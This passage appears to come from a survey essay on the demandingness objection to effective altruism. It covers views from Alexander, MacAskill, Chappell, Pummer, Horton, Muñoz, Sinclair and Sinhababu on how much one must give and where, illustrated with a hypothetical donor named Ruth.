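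Alexander's main argument, which does not depend on fair shares, appears in *The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He treats the standard for being a "good person" as a question of social engineering, and compares it to a price that society charges, in effort, for moral respectability. If the standard is too low, society loses effort that people would gladly have made, and if it is too high, hardly anyone tries to meet it. His own giving fit this pattern. When he believed that no gift could ever be enough, he gave a small amount. After he met people who agreed that 10% was something to be proud of, he pledged 10% at once.

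Suppose that 100 people have Ruth's salary. Each will give the amount the standard requires if it is within their personal limit, and nothing if it is higher. The limit is 4% for fifty of them, 10% for thirty and 40% for five, and the other fifteen never give.

| Standard | People who meet it | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 4% for everyone | 85 | $204,000 |
| 10% for everyone | 35 | $210,000 |
| 40% for everyone | 5 | $120,000 |
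| Each person's own limit | 85 | $420,000 |

Of the three common standards, 10% raises slightly more than the other two. Asking each person for as much as she can bear raises twice as much. Alexander calls this price discrimination, after the practice of charging richer customers more. Society is bad at it, so he suggests that people apply it to themselves. He had repeatedly tried and failed to be a vegetarian. Then he adopted a laxer rule: at home he would eat no meat except fish, and in restaurants he would eat any meat except chicken. He could mostly keep to this rule, and he ate much less meat.

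He sees that a low bar could backfire. If a few billionaires or brilliant scientists can do far more good than everyone else, and strong public pressure works on them, general agreement that 10% is plenty might excuse them from doing more.

Norcross ranks possible moral standards by their results in the same way. Alexander in effect denies premise 1 of the demandingness objection. He thinks people are required to meet whatever standard it is useful for them to hold one another to, and a very demanding standard is not useful. But he does not deny that giving 20% is better than giving 10%, so he has not answered someone who, like Case, worries about what people have most reason to do.

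In *The Pledge*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, he does suggest that members who are asked why they don't give more could answer that it would dilute the Schelling point of 10% and make it harder for others to cooperate. That is a fair reason not to announce that 10% is stingy, but it doesn't give Ruth a reason not to quietly send another $1,000.

### Opportunity and obligation

Other effective altruists changed how they talked about giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, wrote in 2013 of "excited altruism", in contrast to altruism from duty or guilt. In these terms, Ruth is lucky to be able to save a child's life for the price of a second-hand car, and nobody will think worse of her if she declines.

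Each column of the table gives the number of deaths that each of Ruth's gifts prevents, at $5,500 per death, compared with a different starting point. The facts about the gifts are the same in every column.

| Ruth gives | Compared with giving nothing | Compared with giving 10% | Compared with giving 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1.09 | −5.45 |
| 1% | +0.11 | −0.98 | −5.35 |
| 10% | +1.09 | 0 | −4.36 |
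| 50% | +5.45 | +4.36 | 0 |

Someone who sees giving as an opportunity uses the column that starts from giving nothing, where every gift is a gain, while someone who thinks Ruth must do the best she can uses the column that starts from 50%, where every smaller gift is a loss. A member of Giving What We Can might use the one in between. The order of the gifts and the differences between them are the same in every column, so going from 10% to 50% prevents 4.36 more deaths whichever column we use.

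According to the scalar view, these distances are the only moral facts, so no column is more accurate than another and Ruth may as well use the one that helps her give. Maximizers disagree because they think the zero at the best option marks a real difference between right and wrong, and describing a donation as an "opportunity" is no reason for them to change their minds.

Calling the choice an opportunity can also mislead, because it keeps attention on the giver. If I walk past a $5 note on the pavement, only I lose, but if Ruth passes up the chance to pay for bednets, the loss falls on a child, who could complain as Sally complained about Joe's kidney.

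Members of the movement disagree about whether effective altruism is an obligation or an opportunity. MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) reports a 2017 survey of 1,843 of them, in which 56.5% chose "moral duty" or "obligation" and 37.7% chose "opportunity". In 2015, when people could also answer "both", 42% did so, 34% chose "opportunity" and 21% chose "obligation". Anyone could fill in the survey, so the figures are only suggestive. MacAskill adds that Giving What We Can tried presenting its pledge both ways and found that "opportunity" persuaded many more people.

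### A definition without duties, and a duty of 10%

MacAskill led the work on the most widely used definition of effective altruism, which treats it as a project that includes no obligations. Under this definition, people try to maximize the good they do with whatever resources they put in, not the amount they put in.

MacAskill chose to leave sacrifice out of his definition of effective altruism. He compares defining the term to engineering, and aims for a concept that fits what effective altruists do and will benefit the world if people adopt it. In 2015, 80% of the movement's leaders who answered a survey wanted no mention of sacrifice in the definition, and 12.5% wanted one. Leaving it out also lets people with very different moral views take part. MacAskill even left out the claim that everyone has some reason to do as much good as possible, partly because he finds it too weak to be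 interesting.

So effective altruism is defined in a way that makes premise 1 false of it. The drawback is that the definition leaves open a question that over half of the members surveyed in 2017 thought they could answer. *Clarifying the core of effective altruism*, a post on the movement's online forum, warns that a movement can also fail by asking too little to give its members a sense of purpose, and that leaders may be bad at noticing this because they are already highly motivated.

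MacAskill does think that people have obligations to give. In *Giving isn't demanding* (2018), he, Ord and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen propose what they call the very weak principle of sacrifice, which says that most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least 10% of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. They argue that this principle requires so little that the demandingness objection does not count against it at all.

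People are bad at predicting their own feelings, which is one reason to think the sacrifice is small. Mogensen (2014), in *Giving without sacrifice?*, draws on research showing that we overestimate how much, and for how long, events will affect our happiness. Someone who imagines losing her job, for example, expects to be miserable for longer than she would be. If Ruth makes the same mistake when she imagines living on $54,000 instead of $60,000, the pledge will reduce her happiness less than she fears. The pledge, as worded in *Pledge to give*, includes the clause "since I can live well enough on a smaller income".

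The very weak principle requires at least 10%, so MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord can hold that the true requirement is no lower than that without claiming that duty ends there. This gives them a reply to the question Norcross puts to satisficers, which in this case is why the figure should be 10% and not 9% or 11%. If I say that a hall seats at least fifty people, I do not mean that the fiftieth chair is special. Because the principle sets only a minimum, a follower of Singer can accept it too.

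For the same reason, the principle is a limited answer to the objection. Premise 1 is false of a view that requires only 10%, but not of Singer's strong principle, which was the target in 1972, and someone who accepts the weak principle still has to ask what else morality requires. Ord himself denies premise 2. In *Global Poverty and the Demands of Morality*, he defends the strong demands of utilitarianism, Singer's principle and parts of Christian ethics as correct.

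A flat rate can also be too low for some people and too high for others. Aloyo (2023), in *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, sympathises with the project but objects to the flat 10% on grounds of demandingness, fairness, net wealth, and past and present injustice. After giving 10%, Ruth has $54,000 left, while someone who earns $6 million has $5.4 million. Ruth may also have debts, and a neighbour with the same salary may own three houses. Aloyo instead proposes a progressive principle, closer to an income tax than to a tithe.

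### Chappell: the more, the better

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell wants to stop arguing about the minimum that morality requires. His view, which he calls beneficentrism, is that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central life projects. He describes it as utilitarianism without the controversial parts. Ruth can accept it and still believe that she must not kill her uncle, that she has special duties to her father, and that her choir is worth her Thursday evenings.

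A reader once asked Chappell whether membership of Giving What We Can, or half an hour of volunteering a week, would be enough to count as a central project. He replied that the phrase was deliberately vague and best understood in scalar terms, meaning that more is better. He didn't want to draw attention to the minimum, because he thought it should not be the goal.

Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, explains how such a view can guide people without making demands on them. Suppose every option open to Ruth goes beyond the call of duty, but some are better than others. A rational moral agent will be drawn to the best one. If Ruth picks a worse one, she makes a kind of mistake, but nobody has standing to criticise her for it. She still deserves praise, though less than if she had chosen the best option.

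Chappell says this gives us the weak prescriptions of scalar consequentialism: "it is always better to do better". But he does not go as far as Norcross, because he thinks it may be reasonable to criticise a fairly rich person who gives nothing, or a donor who wastes money on a grand scale. So he believes people can do unacceptably badly, but sees no need to say exactly where that begins. Premise 1 is false of his view, since above that vague point it recommends sacrifices but does not require them.

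Chappell's account is clearest when Ruth's options cost her the same. If two charities would each receive her $6,000 and one would save twice as many lives, choosing the other looks like a plain error. But giving 12% of her income instead of 10% would cost her another $1,200, and Chappell notes in a footnote that the cost of giving more is a natural excuse for not doing so. "The more, the better" implies that the larger gift is morally better. Whether it would be a mistake to keep the $1,200 depends on how much her own interests count, and neither Chappell's scale nor Norcross's helps her settle that.

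Amod Lele, a philosopher who writes the blog Love of All Wisdom, replied to Chappell in 2024, defending the idea of a moral minimum. Lele and Chappell agree that ethics should not be mainly about the line between permissible and impermissible acts. Chappell had complained that attention to this line encourages "moral laxity", but Lele thinks people need it to limit their obligations so that they can get on with the rest of their lives.

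He starts from the guilt we feel when charities, employers, activists and relatives all tell us to do more, and seldom ask for less once we do what they ask. He adds that women bear more of this than men. To live well, he argues, a person needs self-respect and a clear conscience, so she has to be able to tell herself that she has done enough, which she can do only if there is such a thing as enough. Once she has met her obligations, how much she gives to the general welfare depends on what makes her own life go well, given what she cares about. She might give 10% or more, but it is not for others to call her lax if she gives less.

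Lele is right that "lax" is an awkward word for Chappell to use. Lax people have fallen below a standard, and if Ruth's conduct is truly permissible, it is hard to see which standard she has failed to meet. Chappell can drop the word and keep his idea of a mistake that nobody may criticise. That idea protects Ruth from other people's criticism, but perhaps not from guilt, which she can feel even if nobody has standing to blame her.

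Lele's argument also shows only why Ruth would benefit from believing that she has done enough, not that she has. He believes that we owe positive help only to people we are directly engaged with, such as family, friends, colleagues and perhaps neighbours, and that we owe strangers only the avoidance of certain harms. By that measure, Ruth may have done enough without giving any money to anyone abroad. But the drowning child in Singer's pond is also a stranger, so it seems to follow that Ruth would not owe the child a rescue either. Lele could reply that coming upon the child engages Ruth directly, but then her duty would depend on nearness, which Singer argued makes no moral difference, and a need for peace of mind does not show that Singer was wrong.

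Norcross could offer Ruth a different sort of comfort. His theory sets no threshold for doing enough, so although she can never truthfully say that she has reached one, nobody can truthfully accuse her of falling short.

### The death counter

That comfort has not been enough for some people inside the movement. The writer Michael Nielsen, in his notes on effective altruism, quotes a former member who recalled that in early 2016, whenever he spent money on something like dinner, his inner voice converted the amount into a "death counter", the fraction of a life it could have saved. Most of the effective altruists he told thought this was reasonable. *You Don't Have to be a Moral Saint*, a guest post on the blog Bet On It, repeats the story and answers that effective altruists may limit how much they give, as long as they give it effectively.

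At $5,500 per death prevented, a $55 dinner adds one hundredth of a death to Ruth's counter. The sum is correct, and it doesn't depend on any idea of obligation. It gives the difference in value between two acts, which is what Ruth would compare on the scalar view. Norcross can assure her that she does nothing wrong by going out to dinner, but he can't tell her that the counter is inaccurate. In practice, she could stop counting by setting a fixed budget like Julia Wise's, which makes it pointless to do the sum at every meal.

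Defenders of the movement often say that people who make themselves miserable have misapplied its ideas, since burnt-out donors do less good. Nielsen thinks this reply is too easy. He argues that if a set of principles keeps going wrong in the same way when sincere people try to live by it, it is no longer enough to say that it works in principle.

### Does morality come with a ceiling?

Others complain that effective altruists have made their message too comfortable. The forum post *Morality Is Still Demanding* criticizes people who answer the demandingness objection by calling large sacrifices supererogatory, with no reason except that this avoids the objection. It argues that if your reasoning tells you to give your last dollar, you need a further argument to show that giving it is optional. It grants that playing down the demands may have helped the movement grow.

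Alexander suggested in a reply that to call an act obligatory is to agree to think badly of anyone who doesn't do it. He thought we could never keep such an agreement about giving away everything above subsistence, since he can't help regarding people who give half their income as extremely good. The poster answered that the problem was how people respond to their own reasoning. Those who conclude that they should make a small donation feel moved to make it, while those who conclude that they should make a large one think they may ignore the conclusion. The poster considered blame irrelevant to this, and said that how much to blame people for giving too little is an empirical question.

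Chappell also replied, and largely accepted this. He wrote that we have very good reasons to do supererogatory things, and that refusing to do them can be a straightforward error. By this point the two sides differ very little about Ruth. They agree that she has strong reasons to give far more than 10%, and that it would be inappropriate to blame her for not doing so.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anyone expected a limit. The fact that a storm would force you to cancel a canoe trip you have planned for months is no evidence that the storm isn't coming. Nor does the high price of an operation to save your legs show that losing them wouldn't be so bad. How much something matters does not usually depend on what you must give up to protect it, so learning that you must give up a lot is no reason to decide that it matters less. In Ruth's case, how much a child's life matters does not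 depend on how many children need bednets, or on what she would have to give up to buy them.

Carlsmith allows that some conceptions of morality limit how much it can demand. If obligations are like taxes that a community levies on itself for everyone's benefit, it makes sense to cap them, because people will not pay or vote for taxes that are too high. Urmson and Hooker both thought of moral codes in roughly this way. But if Ruth cares about helping strangers, as she cares about her choir, no rule fixes in advance how much she should give up for it. She has to weigh the sacrifice against the good it would do.

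He does not conclude that Ruth should give away her salary tomorrow. People who strongly resist an extreme sacrifice may be responding to something real that they can't put into words, and he worries that arguments like his can overwhelm readers who already dislike themselves. His argument works well against anyone who infers that a reason must be weak because acting on it would require a large sacrifice. It works less well against premise 2, which is about requirements, because he concedes that our intuitions about obligation may best fit the kind of morality that resembles a tax.

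The ceiling matters even more if future people count. In *Moral Demands and the Far Future* (2021), Mogensen argues that philosophers since Singer have been wrong to assume that utilitarianism tells the rich to send their money to the very poor. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so a utilitarian seems bound to put improving the long-term future first, for instance by making human extinction less likely, and to help today's poor only with what is left.

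That would undermine some of the more reassuring replies to Singer. Ruth's fair share of preventing child deaths came to about $44 a year because the number of children at risk is limited and a great many people could help. Nobody can calculate a fair share of protecting every later generation in the same way, and another dollar may always do some good. So Ruth's share might be large even if everyone gave. The 10% pledge avoids this problem because Giving What We Can based the figure on what people in rich countries can manage, not on the size of the need.

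## 2016 to 2021: obligations that apply only if you give

MacAskill's definition of effective altruism lets people decide how much they put in, and from 2016 several philosophers argued that morality works in a similar way. They held that if you give at all, you are obliged to give where it helps most. This view keeps the line between right and wrong that Norcross wants to remove, but it seems to demand very little, since giving to a good charity costs Ruth no more than giving the same amount to a poor one.

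### One arm and two trains

In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer (2016) argues against what he calls the common assumption, that if it is up to you whether to give some money to charity, it is also up to you where to give it. He had raised this with at least three hundred people, and estimates that about half found it plausible. To show how much the choice of charity can matter, he repeats a well-known comparison. For $40,000, a donor can train one guide dog for a blind person in the United States, or pay for operations that reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, for two thousand people in Africa.

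His main case is Arm Donor. A runaway train is heading for one stranger on track A, and another is heading for a hundred strangers on track B. You can stop either train by putting your arm on the track, which will cost you the arm. The tracks are twenty feet apart, so you cannot stop both trains. From this case Pummer argues roughly as follows:

1. It is permissible to do nothing, because losing an arm is a very large sacrifice.
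2. It is wrong to do something much worse than you could have done at no greater cost to yourself, other things being equal.
3. Saving the one stranger is much worse than saving the hundred, and costs you the same arm.
4. So it is wrong to save the one, although it is permissible to save nobody.
5. It makes no moral difference if you give up money instead of an arm.
6. So it can be wrong to give to a less effective charity even when it is permissible to give nothing.

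Pummer calls premise 2 Avoid Gratuitous Worseness. Maximizers accept it, but they reject premise 1 if saving the hundred is best overall. His argument is for people who believe we sometimes have a moral option to do less good than we could. He thinks such options exist because helping can set back the helper's well-being, projects, desires or relationships.

Ruth's ownership of her money does not seem to be a good reason to reject premise 5, since her arm is at least as much hers as her salary is. Pummer also asks us to imagine that you can use $1,000 to save either one stranger or a hundred, and that you would miss the money equally either way. Owning the money does not seem to make it acceptable to save only the one.

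Norcross's question about why the line should fall at 10% and not at 9% has little force here, because the two rescues require the same sacrifice. But a similar question applies to the words "much worse": if saving one instead of a hundred is wrong, is saving ninety-nine instead of a hundred also wrong? Pummer suggests that even a somewhat worse act may be wrong when the better one requires no extra sacrifice. He also allows that there may be no single best charity, only a top group of charities that we cannot rank against each other. In that case, Ruth may choose any charity in the group.

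The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan finds the conclusion hard to believe. If three people face the same choice, and one saves nobody, one saves a single stranger and one saves the hundred, step 4 implies that the person who saved a single stranger acted wrongly but the person who saved nobody did not. Pummer replies that the available alternatives can change whether an act is wrong. Giving up an arm to save one stranger would be permissible if saving the hundred were impossible. But if you could save the hundred by giving up the same arm, saving only the one means refusing to do something much better that requires no extra sacrifice.

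### The all or nothing problem

Joe Horton turned this discomfort into a puzzle in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017). Two children are about to die in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the rubble crush your arms, or save both children by letting it crush your arms. An argument with plausible premises leads to a strange result:

1. It is permissible to save neither child.
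2. It is wrong to save only one.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible act rather than the wrong one.
4. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

Suppose you will not rescue one of the children because you dislike him, but you are willing to lose your arms to save the other. Step 4 implies that you should keep your arms and let both die. Horton thinks the best moral view would surely not discourage you from saving a child.

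He solves this by rejecting step 1 for anyone willing to make the sacrifice. If you would not give up your arms for either child, you may leave. But if you are willing to give them up for one, you can no longer use losing them as your reason for not saving both, so you ought to save both. If you refuse to save both, you should at least save one, since that is better than saving neither.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties for Horton's view. The first is that anyone who makes a sacrifice for others must have been willing to make it, so Horton's view implies that she was only doing her duty and that no such sacrifice is ever supererogatory. Horton accepts this, and says that being willing is what goes beyond duty. The second difficulty concerns two people who both walk away from the building. One was willing to lose her arms but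 in the end was too attached to them, and the other was never willing. Horton's view implies that only the first acted wrongly. Pummer thinks a Scrooge should not have weaker duties than other people, so if one of the two may leave, the other may too.

The second difficulty seems to me a serious problem of fairness. If generous people acquire duties that selfish people lack, the demands fall on those who already do the most, and this matters for a reply to the demandingness objection.

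Pummer prefers to reject step 3, though it works in some cases. Suppose you may say something nice or say nothing, but must not say something nasty. Then if you are not going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing. But he describes a case, Hot Death, in which step 3 fails. You can press a button that saves a hundred children, or another that saves the same hundred and also saves another child's foot. Pressing either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony. Surely you may refuse to press either, and it seems wrong to press the first button and let the other child lose a foot for no reason. Step 3 then implies that if you are not going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die, which is absurd.

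He replaces step 3 with a conditional permission. You ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one or neither. If sacrificing your arms could save three children, you ought to save three or none, and if you are not going to save three, you ought to save two or none. Each time you rule out the best remaining rescue, you may choose only the next best or none.

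Muñoz (2021), in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, also rejects step 3, which he states in terms of reasons: there is always more reason to do a permissible act than a wrong one. He explains why this is false by adding prerogatives to reasons. A reason counts in favour of an act and can make it obligatory. A prerogative, such as the one people have not to harm themselves, can only make an act permissible. An act is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh the reasons and prerogatives for the act put together. He gives these illustrative numbers for the building:

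| Option | Reasons | Prerogatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save neither | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Saving neither is permissible, because its total of 11 is more than the 10 units of reason for saving both. Saving one is wrong, because its total is only 5. Yet there is more reason to save one child than to save neither, by 5 units to 1. The prerogative adds weight only to keeping your arms, so it can't justify saving one child instead of both once you have decided to lose them.

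Muñoz adds that a satisficer, who uses a single threshold, cannot say that you may save neither child but may not save only one. If saving neither is good enough, then saving one, which is better, must be good enough too.

Step 2 also has critics. *Something Is Okay!*, published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, defends the view that you may go some way towards helping others without going all the way. If this view is right, there is no puzzle and no conditional obligation to give where it helps most.

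### The donor who will give only to the weaker charity

Suppose Ruth has $6,000 to give and two charities to choose from. The bednet charity would prevent about 1.1 deaths with the money, and the weaker charity about 0.11. Suppose, for now, that she would feel equally good about giving to either. She gives to the weaker charity out of habit, and she isn't going to change.

| View | Step rejected | Giving to the weaker charity | If Ruth will not give to the stronger charity |
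|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the whole argument | None | Wrong | She ought to keep the money |
| Horton | 1, for people willing to give | Wrong | She ought to give to the weaker charity |
| Pummer | 3 | Wrong | She may give to the weaker charity or keep the money |
| Muñoz | 3 | Wrong | She has more reason to give to the weaker charity |
| *Something Is Okay!* | 2 | Permissible | She may give to the weaker charity |
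| Scalar | 1 and 2 | Much worse than the stronger charity | Giving to the weaker charity is better than keeping the money |

Anyone who accepts the whole argument has to advise Ruth to stop giving. This is terrible advice, because her gifts to the weaker charity would prevent about four deaths over a forty-year career. The other views don't imply it, though Pummer's leaves Ruth free to stop.

Pummer considered the worry that his argument might encourage people to stop giving. A donor who learns that her gift is wrong and that giving nothing is permissible can avoid wrongdoing by keeping her money. He replied that bad effects would not make his view false, and that the effects may well be good. In Ruth's case, a donor who switches to the stronger charity adds nine times as much good as a donor who stops giving takes away. The argument therefore does more good than harm if more than one in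 ten of the donors it influences switch rather than stop.

He also considers whether Ruth may stop giving merely to avoid doing wrong, and leaves two answers open. Perhaps she may, although doing so reflects badly on her. Or perhaps she may give nothing only if she has an appropriate reason, such as needing the money, and wanting an easy way to avoid wrongdoing is not one.

Ruth is harder to advise when the advice depends on what she will do later. *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem* describes Sally, who has $500 and could use it tomorrow to save three lives. She knows that if she still has the money tomorrow, she will spend it on a concert ticket instead. If she buys the ticket today, the profits will save two lives.

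Possibilists look at the best that Sally can do over time and hold that she ought to keep the money, but if she does, nobody lives. Actualists look at what she would in fact do and hold that she ought to buy the ticket today. Her doing so would save two people, but this view also releases her from any obligation to save three, simply because she is selfish. The paper proposes that Sally is obligated to save three, but that the practical advice for her is to buy the ticket today. By the same reasoning, a friend who knows that Ruth will waste the money if she waits can urge her to send it to the weaker charity now. Scalar consequentialists drop obligations but still face the difficulty, because they must decide whether saving three is one of the alternatives to compare with buying the ticket.

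### Both, then one, then neither

On the scalar view, the building case raises no puzzle because no act is permissible or wrong. Steps 1 and 2 are therefore false, and step 3 never applies. The options are only better or worse than one another. If each child's life counts as 1,000 units and the loss of your arms as 300, saving both children is best at 1,700, saving one is next at 700 and saving neither is worst at 0. This order depends on a life mattering more than a pair of arms. If the arms counted for 1,200, saving one child would be worse than saving neither, but few consequentialists would count them so heavily.

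A drawback of the scalar view is that saving only one child is no longer wrong. If someone gives up his arms to save one child and, out of dislike, leaves the other to die, the view implies only that his act is much worse, by a whole life, than what he could have done. Most people would want to add that he must not do this.

The view also ranks him above the person who leaves both children, since he falls 1,000 units short of the best act and she falls 1,700 short. That ranking is plausible as a claim about results, because he saved a child. But she can justify her choice to the parents by explaining that she would have lost both arms saving their children. He has no justification to offer the parents of the child he left. The scalar view counts her arms as 300 units on the same scale as everything else, so it gives her a worse score and no justification. Norcross can add that spite shows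 a bad character, but Horton's readers thought they were judging the man's act rather than his character.

Avoiding the puzzle is therefore a weak reason to adopt the scalar view. Muñoz's account also ranks saving both first, then saving one, then saving neither, and it explains why a person may leave but may not save only one. The puzzle does show that a ranking contains information that verdicts leave out. Someone who knows only that leaving is permissible and saving only one is wrong will give terrible advice to a man who is willing to save one.

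### How many gifts does the obligation cover?

If the conditional obligation covers most actual giving, effective altruists can criticise wasteful donations without taking a position on how much people must give. Brian Berkey argued in 2020 that it covers only a narrow range of cases, and concluded that effective altruists must accept that well-off people have at least fairly demanding obligations to give, whether or not they want to give.

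Pummer's broad notion of cost gives this considerable support. He accepts that if you have $1,000 to give and one charity is close to your heart, you may arguably give to it even though another would do slightly more good, because not giving to it would be a substantial loss to you. McMahan applies the point to a philanthropist who is fonder of dogs than of people. If the cost of giving makes giving optional for her, the further cost of helping people instead of dogs seems to make that choice optional too.

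Pummer answers with a variation on Arm Donor in which you lose your arm if you save the one stranger, and lose your arm and get a mild sore throat if you save the hundred. It still seems wrong to save the one, so he strengthens his principle to cover better acts that require a slightly greater sacrifice. He also considers versions for acts that require a moderately or much greater sacrifice, but finds these progressively less plausible. He makes a possible exception for people who are very badly off or have already sacrificed a great deal.

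Attachment to a charity can matter more than a sore throat. Suppose Ruth's weaker charity is a clinic in the town where her grandparents lived. Losing $6,000 would make her 20 units worse off, but supporting the clinic would bring her 25 units of satisfaction.

| Ruth's choice | Effect on Ruth | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 |
| Give to the clinic | +5 | 0.11 |
| Give to the bednet charity | −20 | 1.09 |

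If she gives to the bednet charity instead of keeping the money, she loses 20 units and prevents 1.09 deaths. If she gives to it instead of the clinic, she loses 25 units and prevents 0.98 more deaths. So if losing 20 units excuses her from giving at all, losing 25 also excuses her from choosing the bednet charity over the clinic. The same holds for anyone who would, for her own sake, rather support a favourite charity than keep the money. Effective altruists often most want to persuade these donors.

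Pummer could reply that disappointment about a project is a weaker excuse than a loss of well-being, and he suspects that moderate losses to a person's projects do not justify a much worse act. But then premise 1 is harder to defend, since much of what Ruth would do with the $6,000 if she kept it, such as supporting her choir, is also a project. If attachment to the clinic does not excuse her from helping the children who need bednets, attachment to the choir probably does not either, and she has to give whether she wants to or not, as Berkey concludes.

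The conditional obligation still covers many gifts. If supporting the clinic brought Ruth only 3 units of satisfaction, she would lose only 3 by switching to bednets, which would hardly excuse preventing a tenth as many deaths. Donors who care about a cause but not about a particular organisation have even less of an excuse. Someone who gives $40,000 because she wants to help blind people loses nothing she cares about by paying for trachoma operations instead of a guide dog. Pummer points out that donors can also split their money, so an attachment may justify giving part of it to a favourite charity but not the rest. The obligation is therefore strongest for comparisons within a cause and for donors with weak attachments, and weakest where effective altruists ask people to change causes.

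Pummer later defended an unconditional duty. In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), he concludes that many people must spend at least 10% of their time and money helping others, and that those who do only this minimum must spend it as cost-effectively as they can. For Ruth, the minimum is $6,000 a year, given to the bednet charity or one about as good. A critic who thinks 10% is too much can object that the theory demands too much, an objection the purely conditional obligation had seemed to avoid.

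### Claims and engagement

Another criticism concerns why it is wrong to save only one. Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, calls Pummer and Horton's approach half-hearted non-consequentialism because they assume that people should do the most good unless the sacrifice involved permits them not to. Thoroughgoing non-consequentialists instead start from people's duties and the claims that others have on them, and see no general presumption in favour of doing the most good.

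On this approach, if Ruth gives concert tickets to strangers, nobody has a claim to a ticket, so she does no wrong by choosing a scheme that reaches fewer people. A child in a collapsing building may well have a claim to rescue, and if you are losing your arms anyway, you have no excuse for ignoring it. Saving both children includes saving the one, so nobody loses if you do more. In Arm Donor, though, the stranger on track A dies if you save the hundred. Ruth's choice between the bednet charity and the clinic is like Arm Donor, because they help different people. Sinclair thinks a theory of claims may not always require us to save the greater number when claims conflict. The theory therefore supports Horton's verdict about the building more firmly than it supports a duty to choose the better charity.

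Pummer replies in part that almost everyone thinks it wrong to save one person instead of five when neither rescue requires any sacrifice. If that is wrong, it seems equally wrong when both rescues require the same sacrifice. Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, had also tried to rely less on a general duty to do good. They first propose Costless Good, on which it is wrong to bear a cost to do some good when the same cost would do more good. Because this principle is controversial, they add a weaker one, Costless Aid, which is meant to be acceptable to thoroughgoing non-consequentialists.

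Sinclair's later criticism, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* (2024), would also apply to the duty in *The Rules of Rescue*. Sinclair argues that the potential rescuer at Singer's pond has engaged with the person in danger more than a potential donor has. Someone who watches a child drown and walks on shows that he does not value the child even to the minimum that morality requires. But suppose you cycle past a school with a faulty gate, and have warned the authorities for years that a child will get out and come to harm. One day a five-year-old slips through and falls into the river, and you don't notice. Sinclair thinks you have not committed the kind of wrong that the man at the pond commits, and that most people's awareness of global poverty is like your awareness of the gate.

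He does not think distance matters in itself. If George dials a wrong number and the stranger who answers, hundreds of miles away, collapses during the call, George must call an ambulance.

The comparison with the cyclist is weakest for people who know what their money can do. The cyclist misses his one chance to save the child because he does not see it, whereas Ruth knows that $5,500 will prevent about one death whenever she sends it, though she will never learn whose. Suppose the cyclist had a button on his handlebars that would close the gate for $5, and knew that some child would drown that week if he did not press it. He would have no particular child in mind, but it would be hard to excuse him for keeping the $5. Sinclair can say that this is a different kind of wrong, since he allows that failing to give may be wrong in some way unlike abandoning the child in the pond. He also accepts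 that inattention can be wrong, as when a parent does not check on a child in the bath, but says that extending this to strangers would require a separate account of how much attention we owe them.

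## 2018 to 2023: keeping right and wrong, with degrees

Norcross wants a moral theory without a line between right and wrong, while defenders of conditional obligations want a firm line for people who give. Several philosophers have looked for a position between these two. Some hold that rightness itself comes in degrees, while others keep a yes-or-no line but let it be blurry.

### Righter and wronger

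Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, argues that rightness and wrongness vary on a continuous scale. In his example, Betsy has promised to see a documentary about Stalin's purges with her friend Daniel, but she doesn't feel up to it, so she texts him and stays at home playing video games. This is wrong, but she could have done far worse by burgling Daniel's house while he was at the cinema, or by keeping her promise while wearing a bomb and killing the whole audience. Keeping the promise and breaking it are close together on the moral scale, and both are very far from the bombing, which we can't express by calling each act only "right" or "wrong".

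Right acts also differ in degree. If Toby gives 40% of his income to very effective charities, he acts rightly, and if he gives 50%, his act is more right. English lacks the word "righter", but Croatian has one, *ispravnije*. The philosopher Julia Driver objected that people double words for things that come in degrees, as when they ask whether a drink is "hot hot", but would find "right right" odd. Sinhababu replies with a case where the phrase sounds natural. Two children fall off opposite sides of a boat in a storm. Leif throws the only life preserver to one, and Inga jumps in after the other. Leif might well describe his own act as right, but not "right right".

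McElwee accepts that one act can be more wrong than another, but not that one can be more right. He ties wrongness to blame, and some acts deserve harsher blame than others. An act is right, in the sense of permissible, if it deserves no blame, and deserving no blame doesn't come in degrees. Similarly, some convicts get longer sentences than others, but acquittal has no degrees. McElwee can therefore say that Inga's rescue was better than Leif's and deserves more praise, without calling it more right.

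Sinhababu accepts Lawlor's point, illustrated by the long jump, that a yes-or-no property can depend on one that comes in degrees. But he thinks it is much harder for a property that comes in degrees to depend on a yes-or-no one. Stealing a child's favourite toy is more wrong than stealing one she ignores, yet both acts are equally thefts. A theory that condemns them only for being thefts can't explain the difference, although a deontologist who also considers what the victim loses can.

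Sinhababu still has to say where wrong ends and right begins, and he thinks "right" works like "tall". A building is tall only because of its height, yet a seven-storey building is tall in a small town and not in midtown Manhattan. Similarly, an act is right only because of the goodness of its results, but how good they must be for us to call the act right depends on the comparison. He leaves open whether that comparison is with the options the person has, the options speakers have in mind, or something else.

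Suppose Ruth gives $6,000 and works in an office where most people give almost nothing. Her colleagues may speak truly when they say she did the right thing. Someone at a dinner with people who give away everything above a living allowance may say, also truly, that she didn't. The differences in moral value between her options are the same in both settings.

This avoids the charge of arbitrariness, since nobody claims that the line has any deeper importance. But Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* (2020), points out that Ruth would then be mistaken to care which side of the line she is on. McElwee also doubts that people talk this way. Nobody who says Toby may give 40% withdraws that claim on noticing that he could give 50%. If noticing better options did raise the standard, people could lighten their duties by not thinking about better options.

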